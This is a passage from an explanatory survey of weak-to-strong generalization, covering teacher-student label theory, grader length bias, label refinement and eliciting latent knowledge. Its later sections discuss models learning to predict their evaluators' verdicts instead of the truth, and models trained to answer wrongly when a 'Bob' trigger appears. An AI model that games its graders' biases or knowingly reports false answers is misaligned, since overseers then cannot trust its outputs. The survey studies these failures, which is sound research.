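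average squared gap between the student and its ceiling ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

Here I is the identity matrix, so (I − P_w)y is the part of the true labels that the teacher misses. Multiplying by P_s keeps only what the student could have learned, and the student falls short of its ceiling by exactly this part. The student avoids the rest of the teacher's error because its main features cannot express it.

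Their worked example has a true label y that varies with a mean square of 1. The teacher sees only a noisy version of it,

√0.6 × y + √0.4 × (independent noise)

The teacher's best prediction is then 0.6y plus noise with a mean square of 0.24. Its total error is 0.4² + 0.24, or 0.4. The student has a feature equal to y and a very large number of irrelevant features. It fits the teacher's labels almost perfectly on the training data by using the irrelevant features to memorise the noise. On new inputs those features have almost no effect, so the student predicts 0.6y without the noise, and its error is 0.4², or 0.16. It still underestimates y by 40%, as its teacher does.

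To apply the theory without true labels, Xue and colleagues measure the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels. They kept the student fixed, varied the teacher, and compared this measure with the student's error in three sets of experiments:

| Task | Student | Teachers | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small networks | Last layer |
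| Moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Last layer |
| Science, reviews and reading | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three, and was a better guide to that error than the teacher's size. In chemistry, some narrow networks with long pretraining were better teachers than networks twice as wide. Among the language models with smaller representations, size was a poor guide, but the measure still worked.

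These results confirm a prediction about the student's error, not its gain over the teacher. A more capable teacher misses less, so it tends to lower both the measure and the student's error, and the student may have less to gain. Calculating the measure also involves some judgement. For fully fine-tuned models, Xue and colleagues used the pretrained model's activations as a stand-in for its features and had to choose how many features to count as the main ones.

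Different representations therefore do not always produce larger gains. The best teacher for a given student has the features the task requires and makes its errors in features the student does not use.

### When both models make the same mistakes

Comparing models' answers avoids the need to compare their features. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often by chance:

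similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-no questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

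Researchers trained students on weaker teachers' labels for 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers, a statistically significant relationship (p < 0.01). This confirms the predicted direction for language models but does not prove that similarity was the cause, because tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much room for improvement the teacher leaves.

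Goel and colleagues also found that widely used language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this relationship holds, future pairs of models may gain less from each other, even when the student is clearly stronger.

### Examples that mix easy and hard patterns

A teacher may have learned only the easy patterns in a task. Shin and colleagues (2025, cited in Zeinalpour and Najafi's survey of explanations) studied whether a student can learn the hard patterns from examples that contain both easy and hard ones.

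For example, suppose that 60% of examples contain only an easy clue, 20% only a hard clue, and 20% both. The teacher is right on 95% of examples with an easy clue and guesses at random on the rest, so its accuracy is 86%. Across all examples with the hard clue, its labels match that clue 72.5% of the time, because they are right 95% of the time when the easy clue is also present and 50% of the time when it is not. A student that can recognise the hard clue can therefore learn which label it indicates, and can then be right on examples where the teacher guessed. If no examples contained both clues, the labels would match the hard clue only half of the time and the student would learn nothing about it. Yarowsky's loop used the same kind of overlap to add new clues to its list.

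In related experiments, Burns and colleagues trained models on true labels for easy examples only. On language tasks, large models often did well on the full range of examples, though adding harder ones to the training set generally helped. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved the overall score, but on the hardest puzzles the models were no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. These experiments do not directly test the role of overlap, because the labels were all correct and nobody controlled which examples contained both kinds of pattern.

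### Too much training and too many labels

The theory of early stopping predicts that a student first learns what is right in the teacher's labels and later learns the errors. Burns and colleagues observed this when the student was much stronger than its teacher. Accuracy rose and then fell, often during the first pass through the data, so the decline did not come from repeated examples. When the two models were closer in ability, accuracy usually kept rising.

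Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. But finding that moment requires true labels. On language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the teacher achieved only about a third of that gain. Timing mattered less with the confidence loss, because it reduced overfitting.

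In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues tried other restrictions on the student, which should also limit copying according to the theory of penalised regression. They found no significant improvement from stronger weight penalties, randomly switching off parts of the network, or restricting fine-tuning to a small set of changes. In a language model, such general restrictions may remove as much signal as error.

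Theories differ on whether more pseudolabels always help. In the model of Dong and colleagues they do, because the student cannot represent the noise in the teacher's separate features. In the simplest model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, enough pseudolabels turn the student into a copy of its teacher. Large language models may be closer to the second case. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student had much greater capacity than its teacher. No theory yet predicts how many examples it takes for this to happen with a given teacher and student.

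### Concepts that are hard to bring out

If pseudolabels select a concept, they should work best when the concept is *salient*, meaning prominent in the student's representation. Human preferences between chatbot responses may be less salient than a review's sentiment, which would explain the low PGR on reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues tried to make the preferences more salient. Before training the student on the teacher's labels, they fine-tuned it to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4.

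The improvement is consistent with the salience explanation, but the extra training may have helped in other ways. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so their text could have carried useful information. There is also no agreed way to measure salience before training, so researchers can always attribute a low PGR to low salience after the fact. Burns and colleagues list the difference between language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

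Evidence is also mixed on how the size of the gap between the models affects PGR. A stronger student should have more relevant concepts to select from, but a weaker teacher gives less information about which one is intended. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, PGR rose with the student's size on language tasks but fell in chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR fell steadily as the gap widened.

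### From fixed features to whole models

Most of the proofs concern students that train a linear layer on fixed features, while developers usually fine-tune the whole model. Dong et al. and Xue et al. both argue that the difference may be small. If fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, the model behaves approximately like a linear model whose features are the sensitivities of its output to each weight. In support of this, Burns et al. found similar trends when they trained only the last layer, and Xue et al.'s measure still worked for fully fine-tuned language models.

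However, fine-tuning can also improve the model's representation. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier with true labels on a pretrained model's final features and got 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on a weak teacher's labels and trained a new linear classifier on its features with true labels. This classifier reached 78%, well above the student trained only on the teacher's labels. Fine-tuning on imperfect labels had made the true concept easier to read from the model's features, which a theory with fixed features cannot describe.

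## Errors that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Burns and colleagues trained the final classifier on true labels to read the true concept from their fine-tuned model. Without true labels, a student may learn a different concept that fits the teacher's labels just as well. Suppose that graders compare pairs of chatbot answers and always choose the longer one. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, the graders are right 70% of the time, and so is a student that reproduces their labels perfectly by comparing lengths.

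None of the mechanisms described so far removes the graders' shared bias towards longer answers. Averaging fails because every grader makes the same mistake on the same pair, and the student can learn that mistake because its input includes the full answers, and so their lengths. Rewording a long answer usually leaves it long, so its neighbours have the same wrong label. If the pairs with a padded answer form their own cluster, the majority label in that cluster is wrong.

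Restricting the student model or stopping its training early is unlikely to filter out the graders' bias toward longer answers, because length is easy to represent and probably among the first things a student learns. Selecting labels by confidence may strengthen the bias, since graders may feel surest when one answer is much longer. The underlying problem is that perfect graders would produce exactly the same labels if longer answers really were better.

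### Two worlds with the same data

Any set of labels is compatible with many possible true values, because adding a pattern to the true values and subtracting it from the teacher's errors leaves the labels unchanged. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that this ambiguity can reverse practical decisions, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The learner in this setting has only the inputs and the scores of two teachers, with no true labels, whereas the worst-case results described earlier concerned how many true labels a learner can save by using unlabelled data.

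Their construction is abstract, but it can be read as a grading task. Each answer is technical (+1) or plain (−1), long (+1) or short (−1), and cites recent (+1) or older (−1) sources. The three properties are independent, and both values of each are equally common. Two graders give these scores:

grader 1 = 2 × technical + long + recent

grader 2 = −2 × technical + long − recent

The student can represent the first two properties but not the age of the sources, so it predicts 2 × technical + long when it learns from grader 1. The true value of an answer is ½ × technical + recent in world A, and the opposite in world B. Because the properties are independent, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients.

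| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of grader 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of grader 1's student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | 3 |
| Best weights for graders 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

The student ignores the sources in both worlds. This makes it worse than grader 1 in world A, where grader 1 is right about them, and better in world B, where grader 1 is wrong. A developer should therefore use grader 1's scores directly in world A and train a student on them in world B. But the inputs, the scores and the trained students are identical in both, so any rule that uses only these to decide whether the student will improve on grader 1 must be wrong at least half of the time in one of the worlds.

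The gains are opposite only if the student cannot fully represent the true value. If the sources did not matter, so that the true value was ½ × technical or its opposite, grader 1's student would gain 1 in both worlds, although the best weights would still differ between them.

Both graders also add a point for length, which has no value in either world. Any mixture of their scores with weights that sum to 1 keeps that point, and so does the student. Comparing the graders cannot reveal this shared error, because their disagreements show only how their errors differ.

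### Accuracy and usefulness can differ

Equally accurate teachers can produce very different students, as the geometry of a restricted student showed, so the most accurate teacher is not always the safest choice. In another example from Li and Cai, the student would have an error of 2 even if it trained on true labels. With teachers whose average error is 5, the student's average error is 3 if it cannot represent the larger part of their error, and 6 if it can represent only that part.

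Weighting several teachers by their accuracy can therefore work poorly. It may give little weight to a grader who makes large mistakes about sources, which the student would filter out, and more to one who makes smaller mistakes about length, which the student would copy. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai have not tested the size of this difference for real teachers, and their theorems cover linear students with squared loss.

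### What a few true labels can settle

In the grading example, a single noiseless true label would identify which of the two worlds is the real one, because every answer's true value has opposite signs in the two worlds. In practice, labels are noisy and there are more than two possible worlds, but the best weights for these two graders still depend on only one unknown number, the average product of the true value and the "technical" property. With 100 true labels and a noise variance of 1, estimating this number gives weights with an expected excess error of 0.02. Without true labels, the lowest excess error that can be guaranteed in both worlds is 0.25, which equal weights achieve.

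For m teachers, there are at most m − 1 such numbers, however many features the student has. Li and Cai prove that the excess error is then at most proportional to (m − 1)/n for n true labels. Deciding which teachers would produce a student better than themselves can take more labels. In simulations with a 10% chance of any mistake, about 100 labels were enough when all the decisions depended on the same unknown quantity. When each decision depended on a different quantity, 175 labels were needed for two decisions and 749 for 256.

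Choosing better weights would not remove the point that both graders add for length, but true labels can reveal it. With true labels for 100 answers, we can measure how far the graders' average score is from the true label, and the difference in this error between long and short answers estimates the extra point with a standard error of about 0.15. Somebody has to suspect length first, or search many properties and allow for chance findings. Random checking can also miss rare cases. A group that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 randomly chosen labels.

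### When groups have different shares

Rare groups create a further difficulty when their share differs between data sets. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of cows, which usually appear in pastures, and camels, which usually appear in deserts. The minority group is the animals that appear against an unusual background. In the grading example, it might be the questions for which the short answer is better.

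Their theory covers linear regression on fixed features. The teacher's features mix the relevant information with information about the group, while the student's separate the two better. In the simplest case, the student has unlimited pseudolabels and its group features are unrelated to the teacher's. Leaving out a common factor, the errors are

teacher's error = p + M × (minority share in the test − share in the teacher's data)²

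student's error = 1 + M × (minority share in the student's data − share in the teacher's data)²

Here p is one more than the number of group features the teacher uses, and M measures how far apart the groups are in those features. The student cannot represent how the teacher's answers vary with the group, so it learns their average over its own mixture of groups. That average is most reliable when the mixture matches the one the teacher learned from, just as a fitted line is most precise near the centre of its data.

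Suppose p = 2, M = 20, the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, and the groups are the same size in the test data. The teacher's error is then 2.2.

| Minority share in the student's data | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.8 |

In the last row, the student is worse than its teacher no matter how many pseudolabels it has. When the shares match, the theory predicts a gain if there are enough pseudolabels.

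Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image collections with five pretrained networks. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data increased the student's gain over the teacher. When the teacher's data had few or no minority examples, balancing the student's data reduced that gain. Collecting more balanced unlabelled data can therefore make a student less likely to outperform a biased teacher.

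Their remedy does not require anyone to know which examples belong to which group. After ordinary training, it keeps the examples on which the student is most confident and retrains the student on their pseudolabels. The retraining uses a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a pseudolabel less than cross-entropy does:

(1 − p^q)/q

where p is now the probability that the student gives to the pseudolabel and q is a setting between 0 and 1. When the teacher's data are imbalanced and the student's are balanced, the confident subset contains fewer minority examples, which brings the student's mixture closer to the teacher's.

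Liu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training in 70 combinations of models, data and imbalance, and average accuracy improved in 67 of them.

| Images | Relative gain in average accuracy | Relative gain in accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Faces, with age and gender correlated | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 7.5% | 7.7% |
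| Objects on varied backgrounds | 11.7% | – |

Keeping all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and using the ordinary loss lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5. The method is useful when the student's confidence reflects more than the misleading feature. If graders always prefer long answers, the student will probably be most confident about the pairs with the largest difference in length, and retraining on those would reinforce the error.

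### Why refining the labels may not be enough

A strong model could also correct the labels before training on them. In *label refinement*, a developer shows the strong model some examples with weak labels and asks it to write new labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues analyse this approach in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), using a model that can answer according to several hidden concepts. The task requires a different mixture of concepts from the one the model normally uses. The weak labels reflect the right mixture, but they contain errors within each concept.

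In this setting, training directly on weak labels fails to reach the target even with unlimited data. The strong model's outputs reflect the wrong mixture and the weak labels contain errors, so combining the two generally leaves some of each bias.

Refinement fails for a different reason. Suppose that the strong model can judge answers by helpfulness or by length, and that the task calls only for helpfulness. From the graders' labels, the model infers the right concept 80% of the time and "length" 20% of the time. A fifth of the refined labels are then based on length, and this share stays the same however many labels the model refines. In general,

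share of refined labels based on concept k = Σ (true share of concept j) × Pr(model infers k when the concept is j)

where the sum runs over all concepts j. For a version that corrects one label at a time, Somerstep and colleagues show that a wrong concept loses influence exponentially as its expected labels move further from the weak labels. Refinement therefore works well for concepts that lead to clearly different labels. If the longer answer is usually also the better one, "helpful" and "long" lead to similar labels, and refinement has difficulty separating them.

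They also describe an idealised procedure that does reach the target. It identifies the concepts separately in the strong model's outputs and in the weak labels, then matches each weak concept to the most similar strong one. The final model uses the strong versions in the proportions found in the weak labels. This works only if each weak concept is closer to its own strong counterpart than to any other strong concept. If the graders' idea of helpfulness is closer to the strong model's concept of length than to its concept of helpfulness, the procedure will match helpfulness with length.

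In a small experiment, Somerstep and colleagues used the responses of four weaker models to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. Direct training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, while a simplified version of the idealised procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. A persona is probably easier to isolate than a subtle bias in judgment, and they do not present the procedure as practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their results also concern reaching the target, a higher standard than outperforming the teacher.

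### Human labellers make regular mistakes

People tend to prefer longer answers, though usually less strongly than the graders in the example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the responses people choose, and that people also reward flattery and agreement. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest preference for length. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese preference data, annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

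Some of this preference may be justified, because people often want detail and detailed answers are longer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes. The labels alone do not show how much of the preference is a mistake, so a developer who removes it has to guess. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections for length that lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

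Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a correct solution can be padded without becoming wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares how models trained to predict preferences score incorrect solutions, short correct solutions and padded correct ones. An older model favoured padding, while some of the latest models overcorrected and penalised it. The test could detect both errors because the researchers knew which solutions were correct.

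### Learning the judgment instead of the truth

A capable student may learn to predict what its labellers will say. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents as true, with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the same distinction in a proposal for training models to give more truthful answers. When labellers are usually right, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on most examples.

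In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about this problem for an ideal model, meaning one that earns the highest possible reward in every situation. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such model simulates the evaluator. In the grading example, a model that reported the truth would lose reward whenever the graders preferred a longer but worse answer.

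A model can learn to predict its labeller's verdict instead of the truth even when every training label is correct. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes on the training examples, but would miss subtle faults in harder code. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward in training. If the training procedure favours neither, it may produce either.

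The first result applies less directly to real students because they do not fit their labels perfectly. Burns and colleagues' students came close, however, when each question stated the teacher's answer. The second result does not rule out learning the truth, since a training procedure might favour it.

### Is the truth the more salient concept?

Pretraining could provide that preference if correctness is more salient in the model than its labellers' habits. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Its method uses a pretrained model, without any human labels, to search for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others and no two contradict each other.

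On one task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time, whether it used its own labels or true ones. Its own labels also worked as well as true ones on tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions.

The method fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance, because nothing it had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

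A more dangerous failure occurs when the wrong concept is salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to pairs of mathematical solutions and tested methods that use either no labels or labels only for easier tasks. When they wrote in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, the labels from nearly all methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

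These experiments did not include fine-tuning on a weak teacher's labels, so they do not show what a student would learn from biased graders. They do show that truth is not always the most salient concept. A model that learns to give wrong answers can still represent the right ones internally. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A linear classifier trained on the models' internal activations in prompts without "Bob" could still recover the right answers in prompts with it. It is still unknown which concept a student's own answers will follow.

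A decisive experiment would train students on labels from people with a known bias and test them where the bias and the truth disagree. If the bias is towards longer answers, the test would use pairs in which the longer answer is wrong and researchers can prove it, for instance by running code. A student that had learned the graders' judgment would choose the longer answer, while one that had learned the truth would choose the shorter. With 100 such pairs, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so the test could easily distinguish a student that sides with the graders 90% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time. If such conflicts make up only 5% of ordinary comparisons, a random sample of 100 would contain about five, and researchers could learn little from the student's overall accuracy about which concept it had learned.

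Repeating the test with students of different sizes and with more or less pretraining would show whether salience is the cause. If it is, students with more pretraining should favour the true answer more often, even when trained on the same labels. Increasing the share of training pairs that the graders get wrong would show how much systematic error this preference can overcome. For questions that nobody can check, researchers would have to rely on similar tasks with known answers, but the concept that is salient in those tasks may not be salient in the task that matters.
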